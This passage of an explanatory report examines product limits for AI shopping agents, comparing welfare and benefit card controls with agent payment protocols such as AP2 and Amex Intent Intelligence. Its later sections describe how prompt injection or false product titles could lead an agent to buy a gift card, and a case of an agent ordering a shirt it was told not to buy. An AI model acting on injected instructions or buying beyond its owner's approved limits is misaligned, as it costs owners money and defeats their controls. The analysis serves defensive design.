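| System | Who keeps the list | Who enforces it | Known errors or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health cards | SIGIS, under IRS rules | The till and issuer | Some pharmacies don't check products |
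| WIC | Each state | The till and the state | New barcodes may not work at first |
| SNAP restrictions | States write definitions; shops build barcode lists | The till and USDA | Forecast of $1.6 billion at first, then $759 million a year |
| Fuel cards | The network defines types; the company chooses | The pump or till and issuer | Approved fuel can go into the wrong vehicle |

### Australia's block on gift cards

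Australia's SmartCard already has a product block that covers some gift cards. It is a debit card for people whose welfare payments the government partly controls, and they can't use it to buy alcohol, tobacco, pornography, gambling services or "cash-like products". Services Australia's *Enhanced Income Management and the SmartCard transcript* (2023) defines cash-like products as those that people could use like cash to buy the other banned items or to withdraw cash. They include some gift cards, prepaid cards, e-vouchers and store credit.

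A shop that sells both restricted and unrestricted goods can add the block to its till. The shop marks restricted products individually or by department. If a customer tries to buy one with a SmartCard, the card terminal cancels the payment. The cashier can then remove the item and try again, or the customer can pay for it another way, according to Services Australia's *SmartCard product level blocking*.

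A shop without the software can sign an agreement to prevent restricted sales itself, usually by setting aside one card terminal for unrestricted goods. Shops that mainly sell restricted goods can't accept the card, according to SmartCard's *Merchants Overview*.

The Australian system is less useful as a model for agents because it works in physical shops, while agents mostly buy online. According to LS Retail's software guide *Restricted Items and Merchants in Scope*, product blocking for an earlier Australian welfare card was also limited to shops whose card terminals were integrated with their tills.

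The definition of a cash-like product is also too narrow for some owners. A gift card for a bookshop can't be used to buy alcohol or tobacco, so a SmartCard may allow it, but once an agent has bought one, the payment card can no longer control how the owner's money is spent.

### Approved lists and forbidden lists

The health card and WIC systems use lists of approved products, while the SmartCard and the new SNAP restrictions use lists of forbidden ones. The difference matters most when a list is incomplete, because a missing product is blocked under an approved list but allowed under a forbidden list.

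Suppose a shop starts selling a new brand of toner and a new gift card but hasn't classified either one:

| New product | Approved list | Forbidden list |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | Declined by mistake | Approved |
| Gift card | Declined | Approved by mistake |

Leaving a product off an approved list is annoying but easy to notice. The office runs out of toner, somebody complains, and the shop or owner adds the product. If a gift card is missing from a forbidden list, the payment succeeds, so nobody has a reason to complain, and the owner may discover the omission only after the agent has spent the card. A SmartCard sale also goes through normally if the till doesn't detect a restricted item.

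An approved list can still fail if a shop adds a gift card by mistake, perhaps by marking everything in its stationery department as office supplies. It is still safer than a forbidden list, which can fail without anyone doing anything.

As with merchant codes, an approved list suits an agent with a narrow job, such as buying office supplies. A forbidden list of cash equivalents is more practical for a household agent, but the shop should treat new products as forbidden until it has classified them. This would delay some legitimate purchases without requiring the owner to approve every grocery product.

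### What a gift card block would need

Gift cards should be easier to identify than candy because a shop usually has to activate the card or obtain a code before the customer can spend it. The shop's system could flag any product that needs this step, whatever its name or barcode. This would work less well when a marketplace seller sends a second-hand code in a message. Products such as transferable AI credits would need a clear rule, since sellers may not call them gift cards.

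The payment message also needs a field for the result. Suppose an agent orders a $200 gift card and $40 of groceries from Greenfield Market. The request could include a $240 total, a stored-value amount of $200 and an indicator that the shop had checked the basket. Without the indicator, a stored-value amount of zero could mean either that the basket contained no gift cards or that the shop hadn't checked.

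The issuer could then decline the order or approve only the $40. Leaving this decision to the issuer is better than having the shop's system cancel the payment, as happens with the SmartCard, because owners will want different rules. One owner might forbid all gift cards, while another might allow $25 for a colleague's birthday.

Some card software already combines product and category rules. First Dollar's *Control card spend with Merchant Categories* explains how a benefits administrator can allow everything a supermarket sells by selecting code 5411, or only eligible medical goods by selecting an IIAS category. An agent card could offer a similar choice between "supermarkets" and "supermarkets, except stored value". The owner would have to select only one, because the broader permission could override the narrower one.

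Someone would also have to certify the shops. A tester could place one order for groceries, one for a gift card and one for both, then check the amounts in each payment request. The test should also cover changes to the basket after approval.

The hardest decision is how to treat shops that don't take part. Health cards are declined at most of them. If agent cards were too from the first day, agents could buy almost nothing. An issuer could instead require the check only at merchants whose codes cover shops that often sell gift cards, such as supermarkets and department stores, and give them a deadline, as the IRS did.

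The invented figures used earlier to estimate a category block's coverage show the trade-off. The narrow category block stopped 17% of gift card purchases. Supermarkets and department stores accounted for another 40% of gift card sales and for 40% of legitimate purchases. Suppose that 60% of those shops take part and handle 60% of each kind of purchase made at such shops. Suppose they flag 95% of gift cards and never flag ordinary goods, and that 95% of the shops that don't take part have a code on the owner's list.

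| Rule | Gift card purchases stopped | Legitimate purchases stopped per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow category block | 17% | 1 |
| Also check products where shops take part | 40% | 1 |
| Also decline payments at listed shops that don't take part | 55% | 16 |
| Wide category block, with no product check | 70% | 51 |

Product checks add about 23 percentage points (40% × 60% × 95%) without stopping any more legitimate purchases. Declining payments at the remaining listed shops adds another 15 points, but stops about 15 more legitimate purchases. An agent could avoid having many of those legitimate purchases stopped by choosing a shop that takes part, which would also give other shops a reason to join.

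A version of the pharmacies' 90% exemption would be a mistake here, because a supermarket could easily make 90% of its sales from ordinary goods and still sell thousands of gift cards. An exemption should apply only to shops that sell no stored value.

False reports need a penalty because a shop can gain a sale by reporting a stored-value amount of zero. The simplest penalty would be to make the shop bear the loss when it sells an unreported gift card to an agent that is blocked from buying one. A shop that repeatedly makes false reports could lose its certification. An honest mistake should lead to a correction first, since a shop that risks losing all its agent customers over one wrong label may decide not to take part.

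### Costs and privacy

A gift card flag would probably cost less than the $1.6 billion forecast for SNAP, because shops wouldn't have to sort thousands of drinks and snacks under different state rules. But tills and online checkouts would need new software, and acquirers, networks and issuers would have to support the flag. A small shop that sells a few gift cards a month might find it cheaper to stop accepting agent cards.

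Shops also have less reason to pay for product checks on agent purchases than they had for health cards. Tax rules barred health cards from shops that lacked a product check, but no such rule exists for agents, and agent purchases are still rare. Large retailers that already use an IIAS would be the best place to start because their systems can already check a basket and report a separate total. Companies that pay for product controls on fuel cards may be willing to pay for them on agent cards too.

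The loss of privacy can be fairly small. With Mastercard's *Healthcare Data* service, a shop gives the payment gateway the name, price and quantity of each medical item, but the gateway sends the acquirer only the total for each category. A gift card check could reveal even less. The issuer would learn that an order included $200 of stored value, but not which brand or whether it also included a pregnancy test.

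However, if agent cards have their own number ranges, every shop that checks for them will know that it is probably dealing with an agent, and could show it different prices or refuse the order. Shops could avoid special number ranges by reporting the stored-value amount for every card, but issuers would then learn about gift cards that people bought for themselves.

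## Product limits in agent checkout protocols

The product checks on health cards depend on the shop's till. Checkout protocols for agents, which are shared rules for exchanging orders and payments, can allow a similar check online. The owner approves a purchase mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy. The shop lists what is in the basket, and software compares that list with the mandate before the payment goes through.

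Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and work on it now continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure login. AP2 splits the purchase mandate in two. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and can list approved products and merchants. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and can limit the payee, the amount and the card.

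### A gift card instead of a coffee machine

Suppose an owner wants a coffee machine from Greenfield Market and would accept either of two models for up to $220. The owner lets the agent wait for a good price and buy one alone. If a scammer then persuades the agent to buy a gift card, AP2's steps are:

1. Before the owner leaves, the agent drafts the limits: one coffee machine, either model, from Greenfield Market, for up to $220 on the owner's card.
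2. An approval screen, perhaps in a wallet app, shows the owner these limits. The owner approves them with a fingerprint, and the app signs both mandates.
3. Later, a scammer's web page persuades the agent to put a $200 gift card in the basket instead.
4. Greenfield Market sends the agent a signed record of the basket, with the gift card's product number and price.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies the payment details. The payee, amount and card are all within the limits, so the credential provider releases a payment token.
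6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to Greenfield Market. The shop's software finds that the gift card isn't an approved product and returns an error instead of charging the card.

The credential provider would have let this purchase through. Only the shop checks the items, and it does so after the token's release but before the charge. The results for some other baskets are:

| Basket | Payment check | Item check |
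|---|---|---|
| Approved coffee machine, $190 | Pass | Pass |
| Gift card, $200 | Pass | Fail |
| Approved coffee machine with a $25 gift card, $215 | Pass | Fail |
| Approved coffee machine, $240 | Fail | Not reached |

The third basket fails because the rule covers the number of items as well as their product numbers, so the agent can't add anything to an approved order.

The agent also can't get a payment token for one product, such as a coffee machine, and spend it on a gift card. The payment mandate contains a hash of the basket, a short code that changes if anyone changes the order. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop's payment processor must check that the payment details belong to that order. Ordinary code, not a language model, has to make all of these checks.

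The hash doesn't reveal the items. This protects the owner's privacy, but it prevents a bank that receives only the payment mandate from applying its own gift card rule.

### Approved product numbers

AP2's rule for items has no field for product type. Each approved item has a product number and a title, but the shop's software compares only the numbers. In AP2's example, the owner approves a "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the basket has a longer title that includes the size. The two match because they have the same product number.

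Limiting an agent to listed product numbers works well for a narrow job, such as buying a coffee machine, as do the approved lists that tills use. But a household agent might need hundreds of product numbers for the weekly shopping.

The owner could avoid this work by approving only a shop and an amount, but a $200 gift card from Greenfield Market would then pass every check. AP2 can therefore enforce a product limit only if the owner knows fairly precisely what the agent should buy.

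A rule against stored value would suit the household agent better. Developers can add a new kind of limit to AP2 if they define its data and how to check it. For example, a limit could reject any basket containing an item that the shop has marked as stored value or hasn't classified.

The shop would also need a field for that mark. AP2 leaves the format of the basket to other standards, such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the rest of an online order. UCP already requires shops that use AP2 mandates to sign a checkout record that lists the items. Adding a stored-value field to that list seems much easier than adding one to every card payment message, because the shop already sends the items.

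Mandates can also cover repeated purchases. An owner might allow one order a month, up to 12 times, with a total budget of $1,000. Without a product list, the agent could spend the whole $1,000 on gift cards, though the monthly limit would slow it down.

AP2 prohibits agents from using one mandate for several orders at the same time. But it treats every agent as a potential attacker, and a manipulated agent might ignore the rule. Credential providers and networks may reject overlapping orders but don't have to, so it is safer for an owner to choose one that rejects them.

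### What the card networks compare

Visa, Mastercard and American Express are also building ways to record what a customer has told an agent to buy. Their public descriptions are less specific than AP2's about how to recognise a gift card.

With Visa Intelligent Commerce, the customer approves an instruction, and the agent requests payment details for a specific merchant and amount. Visa checks this request against the instruction. When the shop asks for payment, Visa checks that the shop's request matches the agent's.

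The second check should catch a wrong merchant or amount, but an ordinary shop's request doesn't list the items. If the agent obtains payment details for a $200 coffee machine and uses them for a $200 gift card from the same shop, the two requests will match. To notice the difference, Visa would need the list of items from the shop.

Visa notes that even matching the merchant requires a way to link the identifier the agent sends with the one the shop's acquirer sends.

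Mastercard's version, Agent Pay, records the customer's request, budget, and merchant and delivery preferences. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, a set of technical rules for linking the customer's identity, the instructions and the result of the purchase. According to Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce*, issuers can use this information when deciding whether to approve a payment. Merchants will be able to compare the purchase with the instructions and spot an agent that somebody has tricked.

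A shop that received the instruction "one coffee machine" could therefore refuse to sell the agent a gift card. But Mastercard describes the exchange of instructions between agents and merchants as "future facing". It also suggests that merchants use mismatches between the instruction and the purchase to score risk, which is a weaker response than declining every mismatched purchase.

American Express published its Intent Intelligence framework on 13 October 2026. The customer approves a set of limits, and American Express creates a token that represents those limits. The agent uses the token to obtain payment details that replace the real card number, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*.

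The limits can cover the product, merchant, maximum amount and expiry date, according to etailment's *American Express* (2026). A customer can also make one purchase depend on another, for example by letting the agent buy travel insurance only after it has booked the flights.

American Express intends to check these limits before it issues the payment details, according to its *Building Trust in AI-Powered Transactions with Amex Agentic Commerce Experiences* (2026). This check happens earlier than a normal authorization, but the company still needs reliable information about the basket.

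Hannah Bozian, an American Express vice president, gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for white Nike shoes. In Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026), the agent mistakenly sends the order to Adidas, and the system blocks it. In Inc. Russia's account of the same example, the agent mistakenly chooses Adidas shoes.

American Express could stop an order to the wrong company by checking the merchant's name. To stop an order for the wrong brand of shoes from a shop that also sells the right one, it would have to know what was in the basket. The same is true of a gift card from Greenfield Market, because the agent is allowed to use the shop but not to buy that product.

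American Express plans a separate service, Cart Context, for basket details. Its specification was still under development in April 2026, according to the company's *The next generation of commerce*. The company said in a press release that month that the details could arrive before or after a transaction. If they arrive afterwards, they can help with a dispute but can't stop a gift card purchase.

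| System | Product limit | Who could notice the gift card | Result of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | List of product numbers | The shop | Error before the charge |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The customer's approved instruction | Visa, if the agent describes the purchase truthfully | Visa's checks are meant to prevent the payment |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | What the customer asked for | The shop, once it receives the instructions | The issuer or shop decides |
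| American Express Intent Intelligence | Approved product and preferences | American Express, if it has accurate basket details | No payment details if the purchase breaks the limits |

AP2 has the clearest rule in the table, but that doesn't show that many shops enforce it. American Express had no live integrations in October, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), so its framework has no record of blocked purchases yet.

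### ChatGPT and platform rules

OpenAI and Stripe developed another standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). According to a guide from the payment company Adyen, a checkout begins with a list of items, the shopper's details and the delivery details, and payment is a separate phase. The shop therefore has the information it needs to check the products before payment. To block gift cards, the owner would still have to set a limit, and someone would have to compare the items with it.

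ACP's role in ChatGPT has changed since OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let US users buy products inside ChatGPT, in September 2025. OpenAI began closing the service in March 2026 after few people used it, according to The Daily Upside's *Why American Express Doesn’t Fear an Agentic AI Shop-ocalypse*. ChatGPT then sent shoppers to merchants' websites to pay. ChatGPT Wallet has since brought back a way to pay in ChatGPT.

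ACP also carries product feeds, files in which merchants describe what they sell. Merchants can update them as often as every 15 minutes, according to Mastercard. A platform that didn't want agents to buy stored value could leave gift cards out of its search results. But an agent that went to the shop's own website for another product could still find a gift card there.

A platform can also ban gift cards in its terms. The exact wording matters, because a ban on "prepaid cards" may not cover a coffee chain's gift card, and a ban on "gift cards" may not cover AI credits. An owner who relies on such a ban should check that the platform's software enforces it. If it doesn't, the platform may remove the seller only after the agent has bought the card.

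### How a gift card could still get through

Vague instructions are one weakness of product limits. American Express expects customers to describe what they want in ordinary language. If a customer asks for "a nice present for Dana, up to $50", a $50 gift card fits the request and breaks no limit, so there are no grounds to block it.

Laurence Booth, who runs the payments company Trust Payments, told ABC Money that intent becomes "much more subjective" when a shopper asks for the best option or good value. The owner can reduce this problem by adding "no gift cards, vouchers or prepaid credit" to the request. Somebody still has to turn those words into a rule that software can check, and the owner should see that rule before approving it.

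A seller can also give the product a false label. The shop's signature in AP2 proves that the shop described the basket that way, but not that the description is true. If a seller gave a gift card the same product number as an approved coffee machine, the shop's software would pass it.

A large supermarket has little reason to sign a false product description for one sale. The risk is greater on a marketplace, where an unknown seller may write the description. Limiting the agent to a few trusted merchants would help more than lengthening the product list. A false signed description would at least be strong evidence against whoever signed it.

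A manipulated agent could cause problems when it drafts the limits, before the owner signs them. AP2 assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, the use of hidden or misleading text to redirect an agent. The approval screen therefore can't use a language model, and the agent can't change the limits after the owner has signed them.

AP2's matching rule may let an agent buy a gift card under a false title. The agent could put the gift card's product number next to the title "Coffee machine". The owner would approve the coffee machine, but the shop would compare only the number and allow the gift card purchase. To prevent this, the approval screen would have to look up the product number in the shop's catalogue and show the title listed there.

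The gap is smaller when the owner approves the final basket, because the shop has signed that description. But the approval screen still has to list every item clearly. *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes a hypothetical attack in which an agent adds a gift card without the user noticing.

Some versions of AP2 also let the agent's provider run the approval screen and sign for the user. This is convenient, but the user then has to trust the provider's software to show the right information.

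Ordinary web checkout is probably the biggest weakness because it can bypass the product check. An agent can enter payment details from Visa in a shop's guest checkout form, as a person would. This lets the system work at many more shops, but the form doesn't need to receive the owner's product limits, and Visa may learn only the merchant and the amount.

Once a shop and an agent's platform have agreed to use mandates, UCP (2026) requires the session to fail if either side tries to complete the purchase without them. The rule doesn't apply to a shop that never agreed to use mandates, or to an agent that uses an ordinary card number on the shop's normal website.

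An owner who wants strict product limits should therefore give the agent only payment details that require a mandate. The agent then couldn't buy from shops that don't support the protocol. If it also needs those shops, the owner could give it a second card with a low spending cap and a category allowlist.

### Preventing a purchase or proving what happened

Supporters of these systems argue that an earlier check prevents mistakes that banks would otherwise have to sort out. Bozian told TechCrunch that checking the customer's intent sooner helps reduce risks before they occur, according to Infobae. Luke Gebb, who leads innovation at American Express, also expects fewer costly disputes, according to The Paypers.

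This is a good argument when somebody has both the approved product list and the real basket before the charge. Greenfield Market has both under AP2, so it can block the gift card purchase. The argument is weaker when the company checking the limits has only the agent's description of the purchase.

Critics point out that good records don't necessarily prevent a purchase. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes an agent that is told to find a shirt but not to buy it, and orders it anyway. The shop records the order, the agent's provider records the instruction, and the payment company records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction.

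Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, thinks AP2 meets some of the requirements for solving this problem. But AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records or how a customer can obtain them. Luitel also wants the retailer to check the customer's limits at checkout.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require some agents to keep records of what they do for users. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the shop's order and the payment.

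Evidence is less useful for a gift card than for a shirt, because a customer can often return a shirt, but someone may already have spent the gift card.

American Express plans to use the records to protect customers. Under the terms on its website, it will cover the full amount when a registered agent departs from what an eligible customer approved. The customer must first try to return the purchase where possible, and the company may reject claims based on words such as "best" or "really nice". A customer who asked for a particular coffee machine would have a much stronger claim than one who asked for a nice present.

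The scammer in the coffee machine example complicates the claim because American Express would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud rather than agent error, according to *American Express’s ACE Developer Kit* (Musat, 2026). A fraud claim might still lead to a refund, but through a different process, and the company would have to work out whether somebody had manipulated the agent or the agent had made a mistake.

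The records would be more useful if the owner received them immediately. In AP2, the shop sends the checkout receipt, which includes the order number, to the agent, and a manipulated agent might not pass it on. The credential provider gets a payment receipt, but it doesn't list the items. AP2's developers say an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate would be valuable, but the current version doesn't include one. For now, the owner still needs the shop's order confirmations to see what the agent bought.
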